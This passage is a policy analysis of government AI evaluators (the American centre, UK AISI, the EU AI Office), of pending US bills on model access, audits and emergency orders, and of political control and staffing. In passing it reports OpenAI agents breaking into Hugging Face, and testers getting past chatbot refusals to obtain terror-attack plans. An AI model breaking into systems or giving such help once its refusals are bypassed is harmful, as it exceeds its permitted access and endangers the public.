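Congress has never formally authorised the American centre, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* pointed out in June 2026. The executive branch created it and could close it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would establish it in law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, require it to evaluate AI systems, and let its director send recommendations directly to the National Security Council.

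As introduced, the bill would not let the centre compel a developer to cooperate. It provides only for voluntary agreements and gives the director no "regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority". Refusing would have the same consequences as it does now, although the voluntary arrangement would be set in statute. The section would expire after five years.

Several clauses favour developers in less obvious ways. The director must consult AI developers before publishing any standard or guideline. Nobody may publish information a developer has supplied unless the developer consents, and no federal, state, local or tribal government may use that information to regulate the developer's related activity. The director may still publish the centre's own evaluations, but the bill does not settle whether a result obtained by testing a supplied model is the centre's finding or the developer's information.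 A developer facing an embarrassing report would surely argue that the result was its own information, and might stop regulators from using it and the public from reading it.

These protections also have a reasonable purpose, since a company will speak more freely about a weakness if its statements cannot be used in a prosecution. But the bill requires nothing from developers in return, and they can still withhold their models.

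The House Science Committee approved the amended bill in June by 29 votes to 0, according to Modern Action, a site that tracks legislation. The site describes participation in testing as still voluntary for companies. That month, the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) published a substitute text that directs the centre's security work at "covered" AI systems, whereas the original text applied to AI systems in general. The committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation* lists stronger voluntary collaboration among the bill's main benefits.

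The committee's disagreements were about resources. The original text authorised $20 million a year and allowed the centre to hire no more than 15 technical experts under special pay rules. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the sponsor, Republican Jay Obernolte, called the money "insufficient" and proposed $100 million. He also proposed removing the cap on experts, but withdrew both amendments, saying that nobody yet knew the right numbers. The vote was unanimous, which was easier to achieve because the centre could not compel anyone and its budget was still unsettled.

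### Audits and emergency orders

Obernolte's other bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), contains real penalties. It covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and imposes heavier duties on larger developers. He and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it in July 2026, drawing it from a much longer draft they had released the month before, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

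A "large" developer has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. It would have to publish a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements, and hire an independent auditor every year to check that it follows the framework. A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the same period, would also have to hire a licensed independent verification organization. This private organization would judge whether the framework and safeguards are adequate, and report at least every six months.

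The developer would have to give the assessor timely access to its staff, systems and unredacted records. If the developer refused, the assessor would have to describe the limits on its access in its report and could refer the matter to the Attorney General, who could seek a fine and a court order. An under secretary at the Commerce Department could demand an extra assessment at any time, for example after an incident. But the bill would not require developers to give the government a model before release. Officials would see the assessor's work and supporting material, and a developer could release a model between two reports.

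Under a separate emergency power, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines by reference to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The Secretary could issue a provisional order of up to 45 days on a preliminary judgement, without a full technical assessment. To keep the restriction in force after that, the Secretary would need a written finding of fact and a final order, which would last 90 days and be renewable.

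A weak evaluator would struggle with the timetable. The developer would have 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary would then have 30 days to hold it and decide, and would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. The provisional order would lapse seven days after that decision, so a developer that applied on the day it received the order could shorten the 45 days to 37. In that time the Commerce Department would need to assess the model by its own published methods, if it had any, and write a finding that could withstand a court challenge. If its staff had never tested the model, they would start with only the assessor's reports and whatever the developer chose to tell them. The Secretary could perhaps make government testing a condition for lifting the order, but would first need enough evidence to issue it.

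The same section would bar every federal official, including the president, from restricting a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through these orders. An export-control letter like the one Mills describes would need a different justification. This would protect developers from improvised punishment, but it would also remove an informal threat that may now help evaluators get access.

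The bill would also stop states from creating the testing power that the federal government had declined to give itself. It would bar them from imposing new duties on developers concerning outside assessment of catastrophic risks, including any requirement to provide access to a model or its weights for that purpose.

In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee vote on the FRONTIER Act in September and new language in the bill on containing AI systems (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). He was responding to a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. By mid-November, the bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring. Any of these bills that has not passed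 when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Crowell & Moring expects Democratic majorities to press for rules on model safety, but thinks divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

### A review with a deadline

Of the three bills, only the American AI Security Act would require developers to give the government access to models before release. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, announced it in September 2026 and introduced it on 10 November with the Republican Mike Lawler. It is still in committee. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet, the Commerce Department would write rules defining which models the bill covered. Developers would give the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service, access to each covered model before its first release and again before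 releasing a substantially modified version. They would also provide information about each model's training, safety tests and planned release.

The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days for the review and, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*, could extend it only once, by another 30 days. The developer generally could not release the model until it had carried out the NSA's recommendations, but it could go ahead if the government did not finish the review in time.

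This last clause makes the bill's main power depend on staffing. Suppose, for illustration, that a thorough review takes 400 working days of staff time and that the NSA has a team of 20. The team can review one model in 20 working days, which just fits into 30 calendar days. If three developers submit models in the same week, as could easily happen when competitors watch each other's launches, the reviews need 1,200 days of staff time. Even if the NSA extends every review to 60 calendar days, the team has only about 42 working days, or 840 days of staff time. It can finish two reviews and let the third model be released without one, or do about 70 percent of the work on all three. Finishing all three would take 29 people.

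The NSA's third option would be to send each developer a few cautious recommendations on day 59, so that the deadline never passed without an answer. The developer would then have to follow or challenge them. If the recommendations were based on little testing, the developer would have a strong case that they were arbitrary, and the next argument in Congress would be about an agency that delays American products without reading its own test results.

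Developers would control much of the workload, because they decide when to submit and how often to modify a model substantially. If the 30-day review period started when a developer announced a model rather than when the NSA had a working copy, technical trouble with access would shorten the review, even if the developer acted in good faith. The rules could prevent this by starting the period only once access was complete, but developers would have a strong reason to lobby for the earlier date.

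A developer could also leave the statute alone and lobby for a smaller review team. Fights over appropriations get little public attention, and this one would be even harder to follow because the NSA's budget is largely secret. The law would still require a review of every dangerous model, but voters might never learn that the reviewers had time for only some of them.

The deadline in Gottheimer's clause would still prevent a short-staffed or hostile agency from banning a model by never finishing its evaluation. But it would also let developers gain from a staff shortage. Drug companies have the opposite incentive, because they cannot sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA approves it, and so they suffer when the FDA has too few reviewers. One compromise would let the NSA pause the deadline, up to some outer limit, when it had more models than it could handle, and require it to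 publish how often it did so. Developers would keep some protection, and Congress could see when the team was too small.

The table compares the consequences of refusing under each arrangement. It includes an older U.S. Senate bill, S. 2938, which would set up an evaluation programme in the Energy Department.

| Law or bill | Who can require access to the model | What a refusing developer risks |
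|---|---|---|
| Agreements with the American centre and UK AISI | Nobody | Loss of goodwill |
| EU AI Act | The Commission, when it needs to evaluate | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Nobody | Loss of goodwill |
| FRONTIER Act | A licensed private assessor, for very large developers | Up to $1 million a day, and a court order |
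| American AI Security Act | The NSA, before release | A blocked release |
| S. 2938 | The Energy Department's programme | A ban on deployment, and at least $1 million a day |

A fine of $1 million a day adds up to $365 million a year. That is more than a fifth of revenue for a developer that barely qualifies as very large under the FRONTIER Act, with average revenue of about $1.7 billion a year. For a developer with revenue of $50 billion a year, it is 0.7 percent, which the company might accept in order to release a model a month before a competitor. Such a company would have more to fear from the court order, because defying a judge is much riskier than paying a predictable fine. The Senate bill sets its fine as a minimum and also bars deployment, so a rich developer could not just pay to continue.

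### Bargaining with and without a statute

A developer negotiating with the American centre knows that the centre gets nothing if the talks fail, which weakens its position on every smaller question too. A statute that let the centre make formal demands would strengthen its position even if it never used the power. Officials could then ask for more, and publish results that a developer disliked, with less risk of getting nothing.

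Rep. Josh Gottheimer bases a version of this argument on how companies behave. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that invited developers to submit models voluntarily and ruled out mandatory licensing. Gottheimer's office responded in *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026) that the order's "purely voluntary nature lacks real teeth". It acknowledged that "good actors" had worked quickly with the government after Anthropic announced Mythos, but said the country could not trust that this would always be the norm. The companies that most worry evaluators share the least information when testing is voluntary.

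Supporters of voluntary testing can answer that cooperation has produced more than most legislatures would have thought to require, including models with reduced safeguards and testing in classified settings. A company under legal compulsion might hand over only what the statute listed and refer every other request to its lawyers. Its engineers would have less reason to tell a tester where they thought the model was weak. The AI Security and Innovation Act reflects this reasoning by keeping developers' information from regulators.

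The record partly supports the claim that a statute would make access shallower. Most of the deep access that governments are known to have had came through agreements, years before the EU could enforce its rules. But the claim is still a prediction, because no government has yet run a compulsory testing programme for advanced models long enough to show whether engineers stop talking to evaluators. Lawmakers could reduce the risk by keeping voluntary research separate from the compulsory test.

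It is also unclear how voluntary the agreements have been. Tom's Hardware noted that Google, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs one day after reports that the Trump administration was considering mandatory reviews. One day is too short to negotiate an agreement, so those reports cannot have started the talks. But the companies may already have expected such a rule, and some had other business with the government to protect. If fear of a statute helped produce the agreements, their success is a poor argument against passing one.

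The early British experience is better evidence for compulsion. Developers made a public promise to a friendly government at a widely watched summit, and six months later most of them had reportedly not kept it. Their later cooperation shows that persuasion can work, but the developers decided when to start cooperating, and any model they released before then reached the public without the government's test.

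A statutory duty is therefore worth having for the basic terms: which models an evaluator sees, how long before release, and with which safeguards removed. Agreements can add to those terms, as the AI Act's structured dialogues allow. But the power to demand access has to go to a body that can use it. Gottheimer's bill would give that power to the NSA, while the American centre, which has the testing experience, would still depend on developers' consent. He argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review, but an understaffed government team would have the clearances and still miss the deadline. A developer that already had to spend up to 60 days with the NSA might also decline a second, voluntary test by the centre.

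## Who controls the evaluator

Every evaluation body has superiors who choose its head, decide what it may publish and can ignore what it finds. A developer that cannot persuade the testers can try to persuade these superiors instead. Politicians can also weaken an evaluator for reasons unrelated to lobbying, such as a fight between departments, and this may harm testing just as much.

Officials above an evaluation body can dismiss its head, change whom its staff answer to, withhold a report, or make a decision without consulting it. The last is the hardest for outsiders to notice, because testing continues as before. In 2026 the press reported all four at the American centre, though the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

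### The American centre in 2026

In April the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the centre, then called CAISI, but dropped him almost at once. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the White House removed him four days into the job. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that he was still going through the department's onboarding. A department spokesman confirmed that Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, had been chosen to replace him.

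The change of director is on the record, but the White House's role and motive are known only from unnamed sources. Most accounts attribute the change to the administration's feud with Anthropic. Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?* cites a *Washington Post* report that the White House acted after realising that Burns had worked at Anthropic, although this was already publicly known.

The department announced the testing agreements with Google, xAI and Microsoft on 5 May, but within a week the announcement had disappeared from its website. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reports that the old address showed an error message and later redirected to the centre's own site. The department gave no reason. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, which carries a *Wall Street Journal*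 report, says, without naming its sources, that White House officials ordered the removal while they finished an executive order on AI security. Neither report says that the agreements ended.

On 2 June Trump signed the order, which directed the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to build a classified process for measuring models' hacking skills, work that some officials thought the centre was already doing. About a week later, the *Journal* reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government put the order into effect. Testing continued internally. A White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross's work and did not address the instruction.

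There is good evidence that publication stopped. Ted Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to the White House on 26 June asking it to let the centre publish its research, and the Associated Press reported in November that the centre was still not publishing (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026). The claim about who gave the order depends on the *Journal*'s unnamed sources.

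NIST had held back AI research before. MPost's *NIST’s Unpublished AI Risk Study Remains Shelved Amid Administrative Change* (2025) reports that near the end of Biden's presidency, NIST finished a study that found 139 new ways to make AI systems malfunction, but withheld it because it might conflict with the new administration's policy.

Fall resigned on 20 July, after three months. The Commerce Department confirmed this but gave no reason. An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment was always meant to be temporary, although the department's April statement, as Mitchell quoted it, simply called him the next director. Arvind Raman, an engineering dean, became acting head. NIST (2026) had announced his confirmation as its director two weeks earlier. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by November.

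The centre was also missing from new programmes. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a scheme for coordinating reports of software vulnerabilities across the government. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* noted that the White House named the Commerce Department as a participant but not the centre. Transformer had heard that the centre would play a "crucial" role in the voluntary testing framework. Outsiders could not check this as of September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished.

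The centre reportedly moved closer to the White House that autumn. On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). On 12 October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a story by The Information that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science policy director. A White House official attributed the planned move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November the two anonymous former officials described the informal reporting line to the Associated Press.

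The two accounts are consistent, but neither shows that anyone has altered a finding. The Information also reported, citing a senior Commerce official, that Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios to co-manage the centre six months earlier. If so, the White House did not simply take the centre from an unwilling department.

### Politics or industry

None of this reporting shows a developer asking the administration to weaken the centre. The best evidence suggests the opposite, since OpenAI asked for more support for the centre and talked to officials about preserving its power. This may have served OpenAI's own interests. Analysts told the *Journal* that security officials might slow down releases. A familiar civilian tester with no power to block a model could suit a developer better than the NSA.

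The reported motives are mostly political. In the *Journal*'s account, Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted testing to give more weight to security, and Cairncross's allies wanted more say over testing. So some of the people who sidelined the centre may have wanted stricter scrutiny. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House, warned instead that overzealous testing by any agency could slow deployment. Many developers would agree with him, but that does not show he was acting for them.

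It therefore remains unproven that industry has captured the evaluator, but developers still benefit when results aren't published. A company whose model does badly in a secret test has less to explain to customers and journalists, whether or not it asked for the secrecy.

### A forceful government with a quiet evaluator

In June the administration took two of Anthropic's models off the market without giving its own evaluator much say. Mythos 5 was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Fable 5 was a version with extra safeguards for public use. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that a researcher at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials about it.

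Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* says the directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. Bloomberg's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, which drew on a copy of the letter, reports that Lutnick required a licence before Anthropic gave either of two models to any "foreign person" anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The restriction also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and Lutnick did not say why it was necessary. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at such short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

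The directive's legal basis was doubtful. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an article by Mayer Brown lawyers on Mondaq, explains that Lutnick was treating remote use of a model as an export. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export, and a bill then before Congress would have given the department power over remote use. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

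On 26 June Lutnick let a list of trusted partners use Mythos, and four days later he lifted the controls altogether. He said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable. Neither side said what Anthropic had changed (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models*).

Transformer reports that the centre seems to have tested the model days before Anthropic switched it off, and that Fall received a briefing and later held technical meetings with the company. According to Politico, as cited by Financial Express, he also took part in talks to restore access. But in Transformer's account the outcome depended on people the president listened to, including Sacks, Bessent, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders. Bessent and Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to help restore access. Axios'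 *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) adds that Wiles did not normally deal with AI day to day, but listened to Bessent's concerns about what Mythos could do to the financial sector.

Much of this story may need correcting. A few days after the letter, Hoefer (2026) warned in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that almost all the public information was second-hand, often from people with an interest in how others understood the events. One report, based on a single source, gave a different reason for the controls, a fear that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said officials had never raised this concern.

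The letter alone shows that a government without a testing statute can remove a widely used product in one evening without publishing a test result. This gives companies a reason to cultivate senior officials rather than evaluators. A developer that wants such an order lifted, or imposed on a competitor, may gain more from a call to the Treasury Secretary than from a good test score. Amazon had little to gain from hurting Anthropic because it is a large investor in the company. Governments should also want firms to report security flaws. But a competitor with worse motives could use the same route, and an evaluator with no formal role in the decision could not stop it.

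### London and Brussels

UK AISI and the EU AI Office are also part of larger political bodies. The table compares them with the American centre and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), an auditor that works for Congress.

| Body | Who chooses its head | Who can hold back a finding |
|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | The Commerce Department, subject to the White House | The department and the White House |
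| UK AISI | The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, normally under civil service rules on merit | The department and its ministers |
| EU AI Office | The European Commission | The Commission |
| GAO | The president, from a list drawn up by leaders in Congress, with the Senate's consent | GAO itself |

British ministers could do to their institute most of what the White House has done to CAISI. No statute protects it, and ministers have already changed its name and emphasis once. Civil service rules make it harder to dismiss a director because of where they used to work, and a committee of Parliament can summon a minister to explain a missing report, but only if Parliament knows the report exists. Freedom of information law may not help, because its exemptions for national security and commercial secrets could cover most of what the institute learns from an unreleased model.

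The EU's AI Office helps enforce the AI Act, but the powers in the Act belong to the European Commission as a whole, so the commissioners could decline to open a case that the office's staff had recommended. EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from national governments, which gives the office some independence from a country that wants to protect its own developer. The treaties do not protect the office from the Commission's other aims, such as attracting investment in AI or avoiding a trade dispute with the United States. The Act provides one outside check, a scientific panel of independent experts that can formally alert the office to a model that may pose a systemic risk. An alert makes it harder for officials to claim later that they did not know about the risk.

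GAO is the only body in the table that can publish over the objections of the government of the day. Its head serves a 15-year term, and only Congress can remove them. In spring 2026 its staff covertly tested whether Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini would help plan a terrorist attack. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reported in November that all four gave usable help, in less than 12 hours, after the testers had found ways around their refusals. GAO disclosed the findings without the prompts, the technical recipes or the names of the models behind each result, which undermines the argument that security requires complete silence.

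GAO tested the models without the developers' knowledge and used the public versions, so it could not have warned anyone before release. It does control what it publishes, whereas CAISI sees models early but has lost control over publication.

### Reputation and allies

Some agencies have gained freedom from politicians without any formal independence. Daniel Carpenter, who co-developed the standard for proving capture, studied how this happened in American agencies between 1862 and 1928 in *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001). He calls an agency autonomous when its officials act as they think best and politicians and organised interests accept this, even though they would have preferred something else.

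In Carpenter's account, an agency needs three things to be autonomous. It must want something different from what politicians want, since otherwise it has no occasion to use its freedom. It must be able to do its work unusually well. And it must be known for this among many different groups outside government, so that a politician who overrules it will anger people whose support matters. The groups need to be varied because an agency with a single ally can easily become dependent on it.

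One of his cases is Harvey Wiley, the chief chemist at the Department of Agriculture. From 1902 Wiley fed common preservatives to volunteers and recorded how ill they became. Women's clubs, doctors, state food chemists and journalists supported his cause, and in 1906 Congress passed a food and drug law that gave his bureau the job of testing products. Despite this support, President Theodore Roosevelt set up a board of outside scientists in 1908 to review Wiley's views on preservatives, after food manufacturers complained about them. The board found one disputed preservative, sodium benzoate, safe in small amounts, and Wiley resigned in 1912. Manufacturers still use sodium benzoate today, so the board may well have been right, and the case illustrates that autonomy protects an evaluator's mistakes as well as its good judgements.

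CAISI meets Carpenter's second condition better than his third. Its technical staff is widely regarded as among the best in Washington, according to Transformer. It also has defenders, including OpenAI and Senator Budd. Budd praised its work on weaknesses in Chinese models and its value to American developers, causes a Republican administration might be expected to share. But publication had not resumed by November, despite his request. A body that relies on developers to defend it will also find it hard to publish something those developers hate.

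The halt to publication also does lasting harm to the centre's reputation. Transformer found that OpenAI's published safety documents for GPT-5.6, and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable, listed several vulnerabilities that UK AISI had discovered and none from the American centre. The American testers may have found just as many, but outside groups cannot credit them with discoveries that nobody has announced.

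UK AISI has the better public record, and strong allies inside the state. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and it works with the National Cyber Security Centre. These ties give it influence, but a new prime minister could end most of them, so they are not the independent support Carpenter has in mind. Nobody outside government knows of a case in which ministers wanted to suppress one of its findings and backed down, so its apparent freedom may only mean that ministers have agreed with it so far. The EU AI Office could find allies in the European Parliament and among campaign groups, but it has had its enforcement powers only since August and has no public record of defying the Commission.

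### A regulator with independence in law

Congress tried to give the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) the protection that these evaluators lack. In 1974 it split up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and made the NRC responsible for regulation. Five commissioners run the NRC. The president nominates them and the Senate confirms them for staggered five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. By statute, the president can remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

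In May 2025 Trump signed an executive order on how the NRC should license reactors. He complained in it that only two of the reactors authorised since 1978 had entered commercial operation. He told the commission to rewrite its regulations within 18 months, to decide on any application for a new reactor within 18 months, and to reconsider its model of the harm from low doses of radiation. Unlike a developer under Gottheimer's AI bill, an applicant would not automatically get a licence if staff missed a licensing deadline. But the order capped the hourly fees the NRC could charge for a review, so a long review could cost the agency money.

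Three weeks later Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner whose term ran until 2029. Hanson said that the president had given no cause, contrary to existing law. The White House replied that organisations work better when their leaders share the same goals. The other commissioners could infer that they might also be dismissed if they voted against the president's licensing policy.

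Industry pressure on the NRC is easier to document than pressure on CAISI. Last Energy, a company developing small reactors, had joined Texas and Utah in suing the NRC in December 2024, arguing that some small reactors should not need an NRC licence. There was also a reasonable case for faster licensing. In 2024 large majorities of both parties in Congress had passed the ADVANCE Act, which directed the NRC to work more efficiently. Neither the lawsuit nor the Act shows that a company asked for Hanson's dismissal.

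The Supreme Court had protected commissioners like Hanson since 1935, when it ruled in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* that President Franklin Roosevelt could not dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) over policy differences. The Court narrowed that rule in 2020, when it held that Congress could not give such protection to a single director running a powerful agency. In May 2025 it let Trump keep two officials of other independent boards out of office while their lawsuits continued, and it suggested that the Federal Reserve was a special case.

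*Trump v. Slaughter* put the 1935 ruling in question. Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the FTC, in March 2025 without claiming any misconduct. Lower courts ordered her return. In September the Supreme Court blocked that order and took up the case to decide whether the FTC's protection against removal is constitutional and whether a court can reinstate a dismissed official at all. At the December hearing, most justices seemed inclined to side with the president, but the Court had not ruled by the end of 2025. If Trump wins on the first question, the NRC's very similar protection would have little legal support. An illegally dismissed commissioner could receive back pay at most if he wins on the second.

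The case does not directly affect CAISSI, whose head never had such protection, but it matters to anyone who wants to protect a future AI evaluator by copying the NRC. Fixed terms and a bipartisan board might still help, because a president would have to dismiss people openly and find replacements the Senate would accept. But formal independence no longer guarantees distance from the White House. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, for example, now sits on Trump's Super Intelligence Force.

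### The case for political control

Voters can remove a president or a government but not a civil servant. The decision to take a model off the market depends on more than test scores, since it also affects businesses, allies and defence. A technical director who could make that decision without answering to any politician would have a lot of power and little legitimacy. The director might also be wrong, as Wiley perhaps was about benzoate, or share the outlook of the companies where most experts in the field have worked. The White House may have been acting on a grudge when it objected to a director who had come from Anthropic, but a critic of the revolving door could have raised a similar objection.

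Closeness to power can also make an evaluator more effective. Some people told the Associated Press that bringing the centre nearer to Trump could raise its profile and perhaps its funding. UK AISI's links to the prime minister's office are a plausible reason for its influence across government. The White House can get commitments that a small testing centre probably could not. Its task force met six companies that had signed a voluntary accord on AI safety on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the month to monitor the safety of their models.

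These are good reasons to let elected politicians decide what to do about a dangerous model, but much weaker reasons to let them decide what the test found or whether the public hears about it. Voters cannot hold a president responsible for ignoring a warning they don't know about.

A law could leave the decision with ministers and still protect the finding by requiring the evaluator to publish a summary of each assessment within, say, 60 days, after removing dangerous details as GAO did. To delay publication, a minister would have to sign a statement giving the general reason and send it to a committee of the legislature. Ministers could still keep real secrets, but a developer that wanted a result withheld would have to find a minister willing to sign the statement.

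## Staff and expertise

A developer might tell an evaluation body that a proper test of a new model for biological risks would take four months and so can't be done before launch. Evaluators who have run such tests can say which parts take a week and which can run at the same time, but those without that experience must accept or reject the claim without knowing whether it is true. If they wrongly accept it, the public gets an untested model. Wrongly rejecting it creates a requirement that nobody can meet, which the developer can cite to the legislature as proof that officials don't understand the technology.

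### McCarty's model

The political scientist Nolan McCarty worked out what this ignorance does to policy in "Complexity, Capacity, and Capture", a chapter in Carpenter and Moss's book. He calls a subject complex when officials find it very hard to develop expertise of their own and so depend on the industry. His later article *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* has three participants, who act in this order:

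1. A legislature decides whether to give an agency the power to regulate a firm.
2. The firm, which knows far more than the others about what each policy would do, decides how strictly to regulate itself.
3. The agency monitors the firm's efforts, learns what it can from them, and regulates if it has the power.

An agency that overrules the firm without understanding the subject may make things worse. The firm can therefore choose a policy that suits it, as long as the agency prefers that policy to a rule based on guesswork. As the subject becomes more complex, the agency's guesses get worse, and the firm can get more of what it wants. An agency with more capacity learns more and guesses less, so it can insist on a policy closer to the public interest.

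A simplified example with invented numbers shows the effect. There are ten possible tests for a dangerous skill. One catches every dangerous model and the other nine catch none, but only the developer knows which one works. That test is slow, so the developer offers to run a quick test of its own instead, which everyone agrees catches 15 percent of dangerous models. If the evaluator refuses and picks one of the ten at random, it will catch 10 percent on average, so it does better to accept the offer.

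| Possible tests | Tests the staff can rule out | Average catch from a random pick among the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 0 | 10% |
| 10 | 5 | 20% |
| 10 | 8 | 50% |
| 10 | 9 | 100% |

The last column also gives the weakest offer the evaluator should accept. An evaluator whose staff could rule out five tests would turn down the 15 percent offer, and the developer would have to make a better one.

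The evaluator in this example makes the best choice it can for the public and still ends up with a weak test. Nobody takes a bribe or hopes for a job, so this kind of influence is very hard to detect. The legislature may also see little point in creating an unskilled evaluator if the developer would have run its 15 percent test anyway.

AI testing fits McCarty's model imperfectly, because developers often don't know what their own AI systems can do until somebody tests them. An evaluator with access to a system can discover things the developer has missed, which the agency in McCarty's model can't do. The evaluator also deals with several developers, so if one has run a test in two weeks, another will struggle to argue that the test is impossible. But the evaluator needs staff who can run the test, or at least judge whether the two companies mean the same thing by it.

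### Who works for the evaluators

The UK AI Security Institute has the largest known technical staff of the three main bodies. It reports having more than 100 technical staff, in addition to its policy and operations teams. Transformer reported in summer 2026 that the institute had more than three times as many staff overall as the American centre. If the same ratio held for technical staff, the centre would have had very roughly 30 people to test models for cyber, chemical and biological risks, study foreign systems and help write standards.

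Agence Europe put the EU AI Office's total staff at 140. That figure isn't comparable with the British one, because the office also employs lawyers and policy officials to apply the AI Act. Lawyers can draft a request for access to a model, but evaluating the model requires technical staff.

The American centre's recruitment seems to have stalled. Smith (2026), in *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*, reported that NIST invited AI experts in December 2025 to express interest in working with it. The centre, which had 17 tasks to carry out under the White House's AI Action Plan, wanted software engineers, AI researchers, and specialists in cybersecurity and biology. They could join as federal employees, guest researchers or collaborators from non-profits. By 30 September 2026, NIST's *Careers at CAISI* listed six teams, from cyber to partnerships, none of them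 hiring. NIST described the 17 tasks as still "relevant and as important as ever".

A hiring pause can have an innocent cause, such as recently filled posts or an unfinished reorganisation. People could still join through a small research fellowship with the Applied Systems team, which accepts applications twice a year. But the pause is poorly timed, because the body may soon have to review more models and new recruits need time to learn the work.

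Low pay makes recruitment harder. In 2025 UK AISI advertised technical jobs at between £65,000 and £145,000 a year, and the main US federal pay scale stopped at $195,200. Leading developers then advertised base salaries above $300,000 for research engineers, usually plus shares. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee in July 2026 that people with the right skills could easily earn more in the private sector (FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*). He wanted the centre to attract talented people for "tours of duty", or limited periods in government. Obernolte's bill would let the centre pay up to 15 of them special rates.

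Hiring rules further limit who can apply. The American centre employs only US citizens and expects them to work in person in Washington or San Francisco. The European Commission required EU citizenship when it recruited technology specialists for the AI Office in 2024, and offered them temporary contracts. A citizenship rule has good security reasons behind it, because testers handle unreleased models and sometimes classified material, but it excludes many of the foreign researchers who work at American AI companies.

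A body that cannot hire enough experts can borrow them, as the American centre did when it developed DualChem, a set of chemistry questions, with Scale AI. They announced the partnership in February 2025, and Scale unveiled the test 20 months later. Max Fenkell of Scale told FedScoop that his company had the expertise and capacity to build good tests, while the government understood the risks and could bring the right people together. Officials chose chemistry as the subject, and Fenkell said Scale could do the same in any other field they cared about.

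Officials chose the subject themselves, which was an important decision. But if they could not have written the questions, they may also struggle to notice when a set of questions is too easy. In June 2025 Meta, which develops AI models, bought 49 percent of Scale. There is no sign that Meta influenced DualChem. Even so, an evaluator that borrows expertise should have enough of its own to check the work.

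### What the evaluators have found

Transformer noted that the system cards (safety documents) for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable credited UK AISI with several findings and the American centre with none. This is the most direct public comparison of the two bodies, but it isn't a fair measure of their skill.

Developers write the cards and decide which outside findings to mention, and classified findings would not appear in them anyway. A team a third the size of the British one might find a third as many flaws in the same time, and so few findings are published that its published count could be zero by chance alone.

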